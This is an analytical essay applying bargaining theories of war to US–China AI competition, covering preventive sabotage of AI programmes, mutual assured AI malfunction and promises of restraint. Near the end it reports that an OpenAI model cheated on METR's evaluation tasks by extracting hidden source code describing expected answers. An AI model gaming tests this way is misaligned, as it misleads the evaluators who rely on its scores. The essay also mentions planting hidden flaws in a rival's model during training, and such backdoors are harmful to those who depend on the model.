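Powell's condition is simple for states that care almost as much about the future as about the present. If war destroys a fraction *d* of everything at stake, the rising state's chance of victory must increase by more than *d*/(1 − *d*) to cause a war. The increase must exceed 25 percentage points if war destroys 20 percent, and no increase is large enough if war destroys half or more. This should discourage war between nuclear powers, because a nuclear war could easily destroy more than half of what they were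 fighting over. The effect is weaker if the declining state thinks it can attack without starting a nuclear war.

Powell's argument rests on four assumptions:

- The two sides cannot bind themselves to future divisions of the prize.
- Each can use force to lock in a share of the prize, at least on average.
- Using force destroys some of what they are fighting over.
- The amounts they can lock in change over time.

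The second assumption is the most doubtful. Defeating a rival has rarely ended the rivalry for good unless the victor occupied the country. Germany lost a war in 1918 and was strong enough to start another in 1939. In the example, B should wait if its victory would have less than about a 35 percent chance of lasting.

The history of great-power wars partly supports the theory. Fearon cites the historian A. J. P. Taylor, who thought that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive one. In 1914 German leaders feared the growth of Russia's army. Fearon points out that they could fear this without expecting a Russian invasion, because a stronger Russia could have pursued a bolder Balkan policy that threatened the stability of Germany's ally Austria-Hungary, and Austria would have had to accept it. But German leaders also seem to have hoped at first that Russia would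 back down, so Fearon concludes that fear of decline made them more willing to risk a war rather than determined to have one.

A rising state that wants to avoid being attacked has a reason to limit its own strength. In classical European diplomacy, a state that gained territory sometimes let its rivals gain some too, which made them less likely to attack. Promises are a weaker remedy. Patell and Guest (2026) write in *Demonstrating Restraint* that an American promise not to abuse a decisive lead in AI would have to hold in a future where the United States was much more powerful and its leaders might want different things.

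### When it pays to strike first

A commitment problem can also arise without any long-term change in power. Fearon imagines two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than have a gunfight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other's promise to leave him alone. As in a race for a decisive strategic advantage, repeated dealings don't help.

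In the first example, A had a 60 percent chance of winning. Suppose that rises to 70 percent if A attacks first and falls to 50 percent if B does. A now needs at least 70 − 15 = 55 to leave B alone, and B needs at least 50 − 15 = 35, which leaves at most 65 for A. The range of shares for A that both would accept therefore shrinks from 45–75 to 55–65. If the figures are 80 and 40 percent, the range disappears. Both states would still prefer many of the old settlements to war, but each would be tempted to attack first.

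The temptation to strike first could lead a government to attack preemptively because it thinks an assault is imminent. Fearon doubts that this temptation causes many wars by itself. European leaders in 1914 held extreme views about the value of attacking first, yet they had lived in peace with the same weapons until that summer. He thinks the temptation more often makes other problems worse by leaving fewer deals that both sides would accept. Secure nuclear forces reduce the danger.

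### Stakes that two sides cannot divide

Some disputes seem to leave nothing to bargain over. Two princes, for example, cannot both sit on one throne. If either A or B must get everything, both outcomes may fall outside the bargaining range.

Fearon accepts that states could fight over something they can't divide, such as a throne, but doubts that this explains many wars. States usually argue about several things, so one of them can give up the throne in return for something else, including money. The United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia, and President McKinley looked into buying Cuba from Spain in 1898 before he went to war over it. Rivals could also take turns or draw lots, as Mafia bosses have done to share out construction contracts. When governments refuse such solutions, the cause is usually domestic politics. Since the rise of nationalism, a leader who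 sold a province would probably soon lose office.

Powell argues that the problem of indivisible stakes is really a commitment problem. Suppose A and B hold a lottery in which A has a 60 percent chance of winning the whole prize. The lottery gives A the same odds as a war without the damage of fighting, so it is worth 60 to A rather than 45, and 40 to B rather than 25, and both should prefer it. But if B loses the draw, it gets nothing, and because it can still expect 25 from fighting, it will be tempted to go to war anyway.

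This weakens one objection to the hope that shared prosperity will keep the peace, which is that two countries cannot both be first, however much they grow. The country in second place might accept wealth or security guarantees instead. But it would need to know whether the leading country would keep providing these once it was far ahead, which brings back the problem of trusting a stronger rival.

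Bargaining is harder when the thing in dispute would make its owner stronger. In 1939 Stalin demanded some small islands from Finland, apparently to protect Leningrad. The islands were worth far less than what a war would destroy, but the Finns feared that he would use them to press for more, and the two countries fought. Powell explains that such concessions need not end in war, because a state can give ground step by step if each step changes the odds of victory only slightly. If a war would destroy 20 percent of what is at stake, he calculates, the states will fight only if a single concession would shift the odds by at least 25 percentage points, which few islands would do.

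### The security dilemma

A and B have so far wanted the same prize, but states that want only to be safe can also come into conflict. One state might buy missiles to protect itself. Its neighbour sees that the missiles could hit its cities and buys some too, and both end up poorer and more frightened. This is a security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes for its own safety make another less safe. According to *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, the political scientist Robert Jervis showed how the dilemma can lead even states with fundamentally compatible goals into competition and war.

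Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation under the security dilemma*, identifies two conditions that affect how severe the dilemma is: whether defending is easier than attacking, and whether defensive weapons look different from offensive ones. Combining these conditions gives four kinds of world.

| | Defending is easier | Attacking is easier |
|---|---|---|
| **Defensive weapons look different** | States can protect themselves without alarming others | States can recognise an aggressor, but aggression may succeed |
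| **Defensive weapons look the same** | States alarm each other, but all can still be fairly safe | States alarm each other and have reason to attack early |

AI probably belongs in the bottom row, because the same model can help protect a network or break into one. The right column is less clear. If Fearon and Geist are right that AI will mostly help states hide and defend their forces, an AI arms race could be expensive and unpleasant without making either side easy to attack.

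Fearon thinks the security dilemma does not explain war by itself. A state that foresaw its new missiles would provoke an attack could have bargained over them instead. If it did not foresee the attack, it made a misjudgement, and we need to know why its rival's warnings failed to correct that. This seems right, but the dilemma can still contribute to war. An arms race can cause the sudden changes in power that make promises worthless. Weapons bought out of fear also look the same as weapons bought for conquest, which makes a rival's aims harder to judge.

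War can also be less expensive than an endless arms race. Suppose A receives 40 of a yearly income of 100 and B receives 60, but each spends 20 on deterring the other, leaving them with 20 and 40. A war would permanently destroy a fifth of the income, but the winner would take the rest and no longer need to arm. If B has a 70 percent chance of winning, war gives A an expected 24 a year and B an expected 56. Both would prefer war to the arms race, although both would do better if they could agree to disarm.

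Powell cites a 1953 letter in which President Dwight Eisenhower worried that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might "drive us to war", and wondered whether the United States had a duty to start one at the best moment. It never did, and both countries paid for deterrence for nearly four more decades. During that time the Soviet nuclear arsenal grew, and a war would have done the United States far more harm.

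### Leaders who gain from wars their countries lose by

A country's leaders decide whether it goes to war, and they may gain from a war that makes most of their citizens worse off. Jackson and Morelli (2007), in *Political Bias and War*, call this political bias and measure it by dividing a leader's share of the gains from war by their share of the costs. A leader who would receive 10 percent of the gains and bear 10 percent of the costs has a bias of 1 and decides as the country as a whole would. A leader who would receive 20 percent of the gains and bear 5 percent of the costs has a bias of 4. A leader's gains can include glory, power or a better chance of staying in office.

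Suppose two countries each have a wealth of 100 and an even chance of winning a war. War costs each of them 10, and the winner takes 20 from the loser. An unbiased leader weighs an expected gain of 10 against an expected loss of 20, which includes the cost of war, and stays at peace. A leader with a bias of 4 counts gains four times over, so the expected gain becomes 40 against the same loss of 20, and the leader wants to fight.

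Even then, the other country may be able to buy peace. War would leave it 10 worse off on average, so it should be willing to pay up to 10. The biased leader values each unit received four times as highly as each unit lost, and will accept as little as 5. Any payment between 5 and 10 prevents the war if the leader keeps the bargain. Jackson and Morelli find that two unbiased leaders can always avoid war with a payment if promises are binding, but that when the bias is strong, there may be no payment that prevents it.

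The example also shows why citizens might choose an aggressive leader. An unbiased leader could make no credible threat and would get nothing, while the biased one gets at least 5. *Bargaining with a biased autocrat* extends the model to leaders who stay in power for a long time, and finds that a country able to choose its leader will always choose one biased towards war. Voters may therefore favour a hawk because they expect the threat to work, though this is a gamble because they may misjudge the other country.

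Powell describes another way leaders' interests can lead to war. Suppose war would destroy 10 percent of a prize worth 100, and a country has a 60 percent chance of winning. The country as a whole should then accept any peaceful share above 54. But suppose also that whichever faction holds power gets 80 percent of the country's share and the other gets 20 percent. If the ruling faction has a 50 percent chance of staying in power after a settlement and a 90 percent chance after winning a war, it will demand about 80 before it agrees to peace. The rival country expects to get 36 from fighting, so it will give up no more than 64, and no peaceful division satisfies both sides.

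Autocrats may be more biased toward war, because they can more easily keep the gains and leave the losses to others. Jackson and Morelli suggest that democracies rarely fight each other because their leaders tend to be less biased. But an autocrat who loses a war may also lose power. Argentina's military government, unpopular and facing an economic crisis, seized the Falkland Islands in 1982 and fell soon after Britain retook them. A leader who feared that outcome might have a bias below 1. We therefore can't tell from the model whether Xi Jinping is readier for war than an American president. It does imply that a common interest between China and the United States prevents war only to the extent that their leaders share it.

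### Would uncrewed weapons make war easier to start?

Drones and other uncrewed weapons can replace soldiers who would otherwise risk their lives. Some people fear this will make war more likely, since voters and soldiers' families may object less if machines are lost instead of people.

Lower costs of war narrow the bargaining range but do not close it on their own. If uncrewed weapons cut the cost of war from 15 to 5 for both sides in the first example, the range shrinks from 45–75 to 55–65, and both sides still prefer any split within it to fighting. But a disagreement of more than 10 points about A's chances of winning now closes the range, whereas before it took more than 30.

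A state also has more reason to make risky demands when its costs of war fall. Suppose A thinks there is a 40 percent chance that B would rather fight than concede 75, though B would certainly concede 65. If war costs A 15, demanding 75 has an expected value of 0.6 × 75 + 0.4 × 45 = 63, so A asks for 65. If war costs A only 5, demanding 75 has an expected value of 0.6 × 75 + 0.4 × 55 = 67, so A demands 75 and accepts what it believes is a 40 percent risk of war.

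The effect can be stronger when leaders are biased. In the example from Jackson and Morelli's model, suppose that uncrewed weapons halve each country's cost of war from 10 to 5. The aggressive leader now wants at least 6.25 to stay at peace. The other country has less to fear from war and will pay only 5, so the two can no longer make the deal that used to prevent the war. If war hurt the leader mainly through public anger over dead soldiers, uncrewed weapons would also increase the bias, because the leader would avoid that anger while the country still bore the economic damage.

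A government that loses only a machine may find it easier not to retaliate. In June 2019 Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone. Donald Trump called off a retaliatory strike at the last minute, saying that killing an estimated 150 people would be out of proportion to the loss of an uncrewed aircraft. Six months later, after a rocket attack in Iraq killed an American contractor, the United States bombed an Iranian-backed militia and then killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani. The comparison fits the idea that uncrewed weapons make clashes more common but each clash less likely to escalate, though it is only suggestive because other things had changed in the meantime.

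The United States also carried out drone strikes in Pakistan and Yemen for years with little opposition at home, which supports the fear that such weapons make force easier to use. But the groups it attacked had little ability to strike American territory. China could, and a war between China and the United States would threaten trade, cities and possibly the survival of both governments. Uncrewed weapons would save some soldiers but would not remove those dangers. They are more likely to lead a major power into a clash it expects to keep small than into a war it knows will be large.

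## Attacking a rival's AI programme before it succeeds

A government that expects a rival to pull far ahead in AI could try to disable the rival's programme first. Bargaining theory predicts such preventive attacks when power is about to shift so far and so fast that no believable promise from the rival would make waiting worthwhile. Karl Mueller, in his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, lists targets including data centres, chip plants, power lines, the models themselves and the people who build them. The attacker could use hacking, sabotage or assassination instead of missiles. Some of these acts would probably start a war, but the victim might mistake others for accidents.

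Leaders would order a serious attack only if they believed five things:

1. AI will greatly shift the balance of power.
2. The rival will use its new power against them.
3. The shift is coming, but there is still time to stop it.
4. An attack would prevent or delay it.
5. The likely retaliation is better than falling behind.

If there is a 50 percent chance that leaders hold each belief, given that they hold those above it, the chance that they hold all five is about 3 percent. If each figure is 80 percent instead, the chance is about 33 percent. Two analysts who disagree moderately about each belief can therefore differ about tenfold in their estimates of the danger.

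*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025), a RAND working paper, uses a similar framework. A later version, which Clark quotes in *Import AI 430* (2025), considers what kind of shift in power leaders expect, how well an attack would work, what the attacker would lose by it, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable.

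### Two estimates of the danger

Some writers think the threat of attack helps keep the peace. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that a rival's superintelligence would threaten a state's survival, because the rival could either use it to dominate everyone else or lose control of it and endanger everyone. Other states would therefore sabotage any project that came close, perhaps by secretly spoiling its training runs and, if that failed, by damaging its data centres. A government that foresaw this would not try to build superintelligence alone. Hendrycks and colleagues call this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and they think it is already the default.

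Burdette and Demelash examined three scenarios for a preventive war over AGI and concluded that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. They also found that a state would be more likely to go to war to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from getting one.

These views are partly compatible, because nobody would have to carry out a threat that deterred everyone, but they conflict over whether the threat is believable. If attacks are as unlikely as Burdette and Demelash think, a government that wants to race has little reason to hold back.

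Delaney falls between them. He breaks the argument for mutual sabotage into three premises, assuming for simplicity that the United States leads and China considers attacking. He gives a 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power, a 60 percent chance that it would then delay American AI by at least six months through attacks, and, if it did, a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25 percent chance that all three premises hold.

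That is his estimate of the chance that threats and attacks would hold back an American bid for superintelligence. On the same numbers, there is about a 17 percent chance (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China attacks effectively and the United States does not back down. This might not lead to war, since the attacks might all be cyberattacks and the United States might respond by moving its data centres underground. But a 17 percent chance of such a confrontation is hard to call low. Delaney admits that his premises are not fully independent, because China would be less likely to attack if it expected the United States to hit back hard.

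The state in the lead can be more tempted to attack, even though the state behind has more to lose. The table shows how, using invented numbers.

| | State about to lose the race | State that already has AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Loss that an attack could prevent | 100 | 50 |
| Chance that the attack works | 30% | 60% |
| Chance that it causes a major war | 10% | 5% |
| Cost of a major war | 500 | 500 |
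| Expected benefit of attacking | 30 | 30 |
| Expected cost of attacking | 50 | 25 |

The state with AGI stands to lose only half as much, but it attacks because its attack is more likely to work and less likely to end in disaster. AGI might help it find weaknesses in its rival's networks and defend its own. It would also have seen what AGI can do, while its rival would have to guess.

The United States was in roughly this position from 1945 to 1949, when it was the only country with nuclear weapons, and it did not attack the Soviet programme. It had few bombs at first, its public had just been through a world war, and its intelligence services thought the Soviet Union needed several more years. A monopoly on a powerful weapon can end without an attack, even between enemies. But some people expect superintelligence to leave the losing country at its rival's mercy, which nobody expected of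 the Soviet bomb.

### Do leaders expect AI to transform the balance of power?

According to the passages Clark quotes, the risk of an attack is greatest if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, that the change will be fast, and that the first country's lead will last. Mueller stresses that a belief in AGI's power could cause an attack whether or not the belief is true.

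There are good reasons to doubt that the lead would be decisive. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) pictures AI improving through a series of levels. It accepts that a very advanced system might give its owner a decisive advantage over a country with today's AI, but by the time one country has such a system, its competitors may be only a level or so behind. On this view, no single step would give any country a decisive advantage, so none would be worth going to war to prevent.

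The argument depends on how fast the leader progresses. If AI improves at today's pace, a six-month lead is fairly small. If automated research made the leader's progress ten times faster and its rival did not speed up, the leader would gain in those six months what now takes five years. Such a burst could come more easily from better software, which can run in existing data centres, than from better chips, which need new factories.

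In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr expects AI to advance gradually and unevenly. AI might become superhuman at programming long before it helped much with biology or strategy, where experiments are slow and many causes interact. Mueller thinks major economies and armed forces would need more than a few years to absorb AGI. A government that expected such a delay would have less reason to attack a rival's programme.

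China might prefer to catch up rather than attack, since theft, if it works, is a safer way to end a rival's monopoly than bombing. Mueller points out that Beijing could let American companies do the expensive early work, copy what succeeds and try to use it better. Destroying American laboratories would then destroy the research that China hoped to steal. CNAS similarly recommends that the United States prepare to reverse-engineer or steal AGI if China builds it first. It also wants Washington to run an exercise on when and how to intervene to stop China from developing AGI.

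The evidence suggests that Beijing does not yet see AGI as decisive. In August 2026 CNAS concluded that AGI was becoming a higher priority in China but was not the "North Star" for the country's AI community that it is in Silicon Valley, and might never be. Mazarr says that most reports on official Chinese thinking find no sign that officials expect a moment of great strategic weakness soon. Chinese experts see the competition as gradual and think that putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. Delaney says that influential people in China are more likely than Americans to doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence.

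This evidence suggests a lower risk of a Chinese attack in the near future, but it is less reassuring about later years. If the sceptics in Beijing are wrong, they might realise it only when American AI is already improving very quickly. China would then have little time to negotiate or catch up, and sabotage might be one of its few remaining options.

### Would the rival abuse its lead?

Leaders would attack another state's AI programme only if they feared what that state would do with its power. An American monopoly on superintelligence would leave Britain as defenceless as China, yet nobody expects Britain to bomb American data centres. Burdette and Demelash say this fear can be of extreme demands as well as war, because a dominant rival might get what it wanted without fighting.

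Nuclear programmes provide some evidence on how much hostility matters. The political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps studied cases from 1941 to 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, another's nuclear facilities. States were more likely to do so if they had fought the other country before, if it was highly autocratic, or if the two had very different foreign policy interests. China and the United States fit this pattern fairly well, since they fought each other in Korea from 1950 to 1953 and their interests clash over Taiwan.

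Delaney points out that the United States has sometimes tried to overthrow governments it saw as a challenge to its core interests. Chinese leaders, who want above all to stay in power, could reasonably fear the same treatment. However, even a dominant United States might choose not to confront China, because it would lose trade and have to divert resources from its own AI-driven growth.

A government could also fear a private company. According to Patell and Guest, Chinese military researchers treated AlphaGo, a program that beat the best human players of the board game Go, as evidence of American state power. But AlphaGo came from DeepMind, a London company owned by Google. China might therefore blame the US government for a project that it neither runs nor fully understands.

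### Would they see it coming, and could they stop it?

Delaney thinks an intelligence explosion would be dangerous if it took months to years. One that took a few weeks might be over before a rival noticed, and one that took decades would probably not produce a decisive lead. Over months to years, China would have time to react, especially since American AI companies are probably not secure enough to keep out Chinese spies.

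Spies can more easily report what a laboratory has built than what it will build next. On 20 September 1949, the CIA still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date of the first Soviet atomic bomb. The Soviet Union had tested one three weeks earlier, so American leaders would have missed their chance if they had been waiting for the last safe moment to attack.

A rival may also see no obvious moment to attack. A country could expand its computing power in steps of 10 percent and have almost ten times as much after 24 steps, without any single step looking like a reason for war. AI self-improvement has no clear starting point either, because AI already does part of the work of building new AI, and its share can grow a little each month. Rendall and colleagues add that leaders with no experience of an intelligence explosion may dismiss the idea as science fiction. Such complacency makes preventive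 war less likely, but it also makes leaders less careful about losing control of their own AI.

Even a well-timed attack might only delay a rival's programme. In 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor, and Iraq responded with a larger, secret nuclear programme that lasted until the 1991 Gulf War. Around 2010 the Stuxnet computer worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, destroyed about a thousand of Iran's uranium centrifuges. Iran replaced them and went on enriching uranium, and in June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed its enrichment plants.

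A delay might be enough in AI, however. If China is six or seven months behind, setting American developers back by six months would remove most of their lead. The effect would last only if China could repeat the attack or use the time to move ahead.

In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025), Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr doubt that either country could do this by force. As Mazarr recalls their argument, neither can hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Delaney replies that computing power is still concentrated in fairly few places, which are easy to sabotage. An attacker might hire local criminals to cut fibre-optic cables or damage the connections to the power grid. It could also insert hidden flaws into a model during training, or merely claim to have done so, and the American armed forces might then stop trusting their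 own AI.

These two positions are partly compatible, because damaging a few large data centres is much easier than destroying a whole industry. Those centres matter most if developers need them to train the leading model, and less if developers can spread training across many sites. Copies of an existing model can also survive the loss of any one building.

### Retaliation and desperation

Israel could bomb Iraq's Osirak reactor because Iraq had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. A major power that attacked another's AI programme would face a much more dangerous opponent. States have held back from attacking a rival's nuclear programme even when the rival was weaker.

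In 1963 and 1964 American officials discussed attacking China's nuclear sites before its first bomb test. They decided against an unprovoked attack, although they knew the test was coming, regarded Mao Zedong's government as aggressive, and faced a China that could not yet hit the United States with a nuclear weapon. One State Department study had concluded that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of power much, and bombing would probably only have delayed the programme. In 1969, after Soviet and Chinese troops had fought on their border, a Soviet official asked an American diplomat how Washington would react to a Soviet attack on China's nuclear facilities, but the Soviet Union never carried out such an attack.

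These cases support the low estimate of the danger. But a few Chinese bombs did not threaten to end American or Soviet power, so the cases are weaker evidence of how leaders would act if they expected a rival's superintelligence to end their power.

An attacker also has to choose between a large effect and a small risk. Mueller thinks America's armed forces and nuclear weapons would probably discourage large attacks on its infrastructure. There must be some level below which an attack would not provoke nuclear retaliation, but nobody can be sure where it is. An attacker could try to stay well below it with covert sabotage, but sabotage small enough to hide may also be too small to stop the programme. If several small attacks fail, the attacker has to give up or try something bigger.

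Using missiles would be especially dangerous because a long-range missile flying towards a data centre in Texas would look much the same on radar whether it carried ordinary explosives or a nuclear warhead. Delaney notes that AI infrastructure is closely tied to the rest of the economy and the armed forces, so the victim might see an attack on it as more aggressive than the attacker intended.

Threatening to respond in kind may not deter an attack. If the United States promised to destroy a Chinese data centre for every American one, China might accept the exchange. Mueller compares this to chess, where a player who is losing may be happy to trade a rook for the opponent's queen. To deter such an attacker, the United States would have to threaten something worse than the loss of its AI, and the attacker might doubt that it would carry out the threat.

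Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941 shows how leaders can choose a war they will probably lose. Japan was running short of oil and falling behind at sea. Its navy was about 70 percent as strong as the American navy in late 1941, and Japanese planners expected that figure to fall to about 30 percent by 1944, as American shipyards finished the fleet Congress had approved in 1940. Admiral Yamamoto Isoroku, who planned the attack, doubted that Japan could win a long war against the United States. But to get the oil back peacefully, Japan would have had to give up much of what it had conquered in China. Its leaders found that intolerable, and they chose to fight before they lost their small chance of victory.

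Mueller thinks Chinese leaders who faced a decisive defeat in the race to AGI might feel similarly desperate. Suppose an attack on the leader's programme has a 40 percent chance of working, a 40 percent chance of causing a nuclear war that does 1,000 units of harm, and a 20 percent chance of failing without a war, which leaves the attacker behind. If falling behind does 200 units of harm, the expected harm from attacking is 400 + 40 = 440, and a rational government would rather fall behind. If falling behind does 900 units of harm, the expected harm from attacking is 400 + 180 = 580, and the government attacks. The decision changes because falling behind is worse in the second case, even though the risk of nuclear war is the same.

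Clark quotes RAND authors as saying that leaders who expected subjugation and thought they could avoid a general war "might roll the iron dice". Japan in 1941 is not a close parallel because it was already fighting a large war in China, and the United States did not yet have weapons that could destroy Japanese cities within hours.

### Could threats of sabotage keep the peace?

The threat of such a dangerous attack might persuade both countries to slow down, an idea called mutual assured AI malfunction. Mazarr argues that comparing this with the Cold War gets the logic backwards. Mutual assured destruction was stable because each side could retaliate after a nuclear attack, so neither could gain by striking first. Under mutual assured AI malfunction, a state must be ready to strike first in response to its rival's research. Each would watch the other's laboratories with near paranoia, and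 a mistaken report could start a war.

Mazarr points out that the threat of attack might also stop working once a country reaches superintelligence, because that country could then block the attack. A racing government may therefore hope to reach that point quickly and in secret, while its rival has reason to attack before it is sure that it needs to.

Critics have also asked what would trigger an attack. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for a halt to superintelligence, argued in 2025 that deterrence would need clearer limits that apply earlier. That year, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney argued that mutual sabotage would be less stable than nuclear deterrence, because states can see less of each other's AI projects and cannot be sure that sabotage will work.

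Delaney has since collected replies to these objections. He writes that vague limits can still deter. Nobody knows exactly what a Russian aircraft would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, but Russia would probably be bolder if it knew that NATO would never shoot. An attacker can also make its limits clear by starting small. If a cyberattack follows each large training run, the other side learns what its rival will not accept and has time to negotiate before anyone uses missiles. This seems a good answer if AI progress is slow, but a weaker one if an intelligence explosion leaves only a few months to send and understand such signals.

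Whether the United States would give way is just as uncertain. Delaney thinks most Americans care much more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating the world. China could make a compromise easier by limiting its own AI as well. If it sabotaged American projects while racing ahead with its own, the United States would probably escalate. An American president might also refuse a deal that would leave the country better off, for fear of looking weak. A president could reduce the embarrassment by presenting a slowdown as a response to America's own safety concerns.

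Replying to critics, Hendrycks and Adam Khoja write that "states cannot trust that rivals won't use ASI against them" (ASI is artificial superintelligence), a line that Patell and Guest quote. If so, removing the threat of sabotage would not remove the fear that leads states to consider it. This is a fair point against simply abandoning deterrence, but it does not show that the threats would work.

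Mutual sabotage could be desirable even if it is dangerous. Delaney compares a slowdown that the two countries negotiate under threat, a nuclear war caused by those threats, and an uninterrupted American race. Someone who thinks an uninterrupted race would probably end in loss of control over AI might accept some risk of war to slow it down, but people who expect developers to keep control, or who think nuclear war would be far worse than American dominance, would not.

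A supporter of mutual sabotage would build data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people and be less likely to escalate. Someone who wanted to deter attacks might build them near civilians, which Mueller notes makes escalation look more probable. Delaney adds that supporters of sabotage should not want the strongest possible cybersecurity, because China might bomb American projects if it could neither see inside them nor hack them. But weak security would also help criminals and terrorists steal dangerous models. The strategy of Hendrycks and colleagues includes keeping advanced AI away from such groups, which is hard to combine with the threat of sabotage.

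### Making an attack less tempting

Mueller groups the ways of preventing an attack into three strategies: *protect and preempt*, which relies on denial; *threaten and respond*, which relies on punishment; and *reassure and reward*, which makes peace more attractive to the rival.

Protection includes hiding and hardening data centres, guarding researchers, and keeping spare capacity so that no single loss ends the programme. It does not depend on anyone believing a threat. But a state has to pay for it in advance, and building spare capacity slows its own progress. An AI industry has many weak points, and guarding nine of ten may achieve little if the attacker can choose to hit the tenth. The "preempt" part means weakening the rival's ability to attack before it can use it, which could start the war that the strategy is meant to prevent.

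Threats require fewer resources in advance, especially for the United States and China, which already have powerful armed forces. A government can make a threat more believable by announcing which acts it will punish, but the rival may then feel safe doing everything just short of them. Leaders also dislike being bound by their own warnings, and both American and Russian leaders have often failed to act on theirs.

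Rewards might include exchanges of technology or openness about a project's purpose. Mueller writes that they work best when the benefits continue only as long as the other side behaves well. He doubts that reassurance will help much between Washington and Beijing soon, because reputations change slowly and rivals trust actions more than words. A government that is visibly racing will struggle to convince others that it means no harm.

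These strategies can undermine one another. A country cannot both protect its data centres and reassure its rival by leaving them vulnerable, and sharing technology may help the rival attack. A few measures avoid this problem. The ability to trace cyberattacks and sabotage helps to deter them without threatening countries that are not planning any, and spare data centres limit the damage from an attack without being weapons themselves.

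Frelinger and Mueller (2026) build a plan on such measures in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. In nuclear strategy, "riding out" an attack means absorbing it and still being able to respond. Their plan would make the American AI industry resilient and prepare the armed forces to counter whatever new weapons a rival develops with AI. It aims to avoid disaster however the race turns out, rather than to win the race or slow it down. A country that could withstand a rival's AGI for some years would have less reason to attack the rival's laboratories in a panic.

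Mazarr's alternative to mutual sabotage, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium, includes a formal promise by each country not to attack the other's AI programme. He also wants the United States to gather better intelligence about Chinese AI and invest enough to avoid falling badly behind. He expects AI to cause many separate dangers, such as new pathogens and attacks on power grids, rather than one sudden bid for domination. Stronger defences would help against these dangers even if no government planned a preventive attack.

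If American data centres became impossible to sabotage, China would lose an easy way to slow the United States down but would still fear American superintelligence. It might even attack while the defences were being built. Resilience is therefore safest when each country can withstand the other's AI as well as its attacks, and when neither seems close to a decisive lead.

### Promising not to use a decisive advantage

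A state could also try to reduce its rivals' fear. Patell and Guest ask how the United States could convince others that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, even if it could. They call this policy *restraint*, and it would not require the United States to stop developing AI.

One difficulty is that the United States might gain far more by breaking the promise than it would lose. Suppose an aggressive American government values dominating China at 100 and the reputation it would lose by breaking a public promise at 20. It would make the promise, wait until it was strong enough, and break it. As in the stag hunt, a peaceful government would make the same promise, so China would learn little from it. For China to tell the two governments apart, the penalty for breaking the promise would have to exceed 100. Ordinary embarrassment would not be enough, since American voters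 might not punish a president for successfully breaking a promise to a rival, and a dominant United States would have less to fear from other countries' anger.

Another difficulty is that governments change. If each presidential election had a 20 percent chance of producing an aggressive government, three elections would have about a 49 percent chance of producing at least one. Leaders may also change in office, because overwhelming power could tempt people who had never wanted it.

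Patell and Guest therefore consider "foreclosure guarantees", measures that would make domination difficult as well as embarrassing. The United States could, for instance, write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules its AI systems follow. Delaney suggests that such a system could refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and could also block attempts to build a system without the safeguard. But China would need a way to verify that the rule was in place, and the United States might not want to bind itself so tightly.

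Patell and Guest think China would be very hard to reassure if it were certain that the United States was about to gain a decisive advantage, though new technology combined with many policy measures might do it. In practice, China would probably be unsure. For example, it might see a 50 percent chance that AI can give anyone such an advantage, an 80 percent chance that the United States would then be the one to get it, and an 80 percent chance that the United States would use it to destroy Chinese power. The combined risk would be 32 percent. If China would attack only above 20 percent, the United States could prevent the attack without winning China's full trust, because lowering its last estimate from 80 to 45 percent would bring the combined risk to 18 percent.

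If China expected to catch up in five years, it might need to believe the American promise of restraint only for that long.

Patell and Guest argue that all this would protect the United States, because a preventive war would be terrible even for the winner, though some Americans would see it as a concession to a rival. During the Cold War, the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces to keep relations with the Soviet Union stable rather than to win a war. The comparison is encouraging but limited, because the Soviet Union could count many American missiles by satellite and had its own weapons if the Americans changed their minds. China could rely on American restraint most safely if it, too, kept weapons that American AI could not disable.

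## Misjudging how capable a rival's AI is

A government deciding whether to attack a rival's AI programme, trust the rival's promises or try to catch up needs to know what the rival's AI can do. During the Cold War, the superpowers learned to count each other's missile silos from space, but there is much less to count when judging a rival's AI.

### What outsiders can see

A data centre's size and electricity use roughly indicate how many chips it holds, but not what the chips are doing. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage adds that it is not always clear who controls the chips, because one country may run a data centre located in another. The efficiency of a developer's algorithms also matters, and it can't be seen from above. If one developer's training methods are four times as efficient as another's, its 100,000 chips do the work of 400,000.

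Companies also keep their best models private for a while. Between August and October 2026, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining internal data at Anthropic. METR saw test scores for three models that were better than any the public had seen, according to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI). A foreign analyst who tested only the public models would have underestimated the company's AI.

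Even when a model is public, a state with more chips can get more out of it. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI and International Security* that many tasks a model fails when it reasons briefly become possible when it has enough computing power to reason for longer. Military uses are harder still to judge from outside, because they depend on secret data, the weapons connected to the AI and whether officers trust it.

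### Measuring a model with full access

METR is best known for measuring a model's *50 percent time horizon*, which is how long a skilled human needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, a new OpenAI model (METR 2026). OpenAI gave METR both the finished model and a version without guardrails, along with the model's raw reasoning, which users do not normally see.

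GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same way. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The model's result depended on how METR scored attempts that involved cheating.

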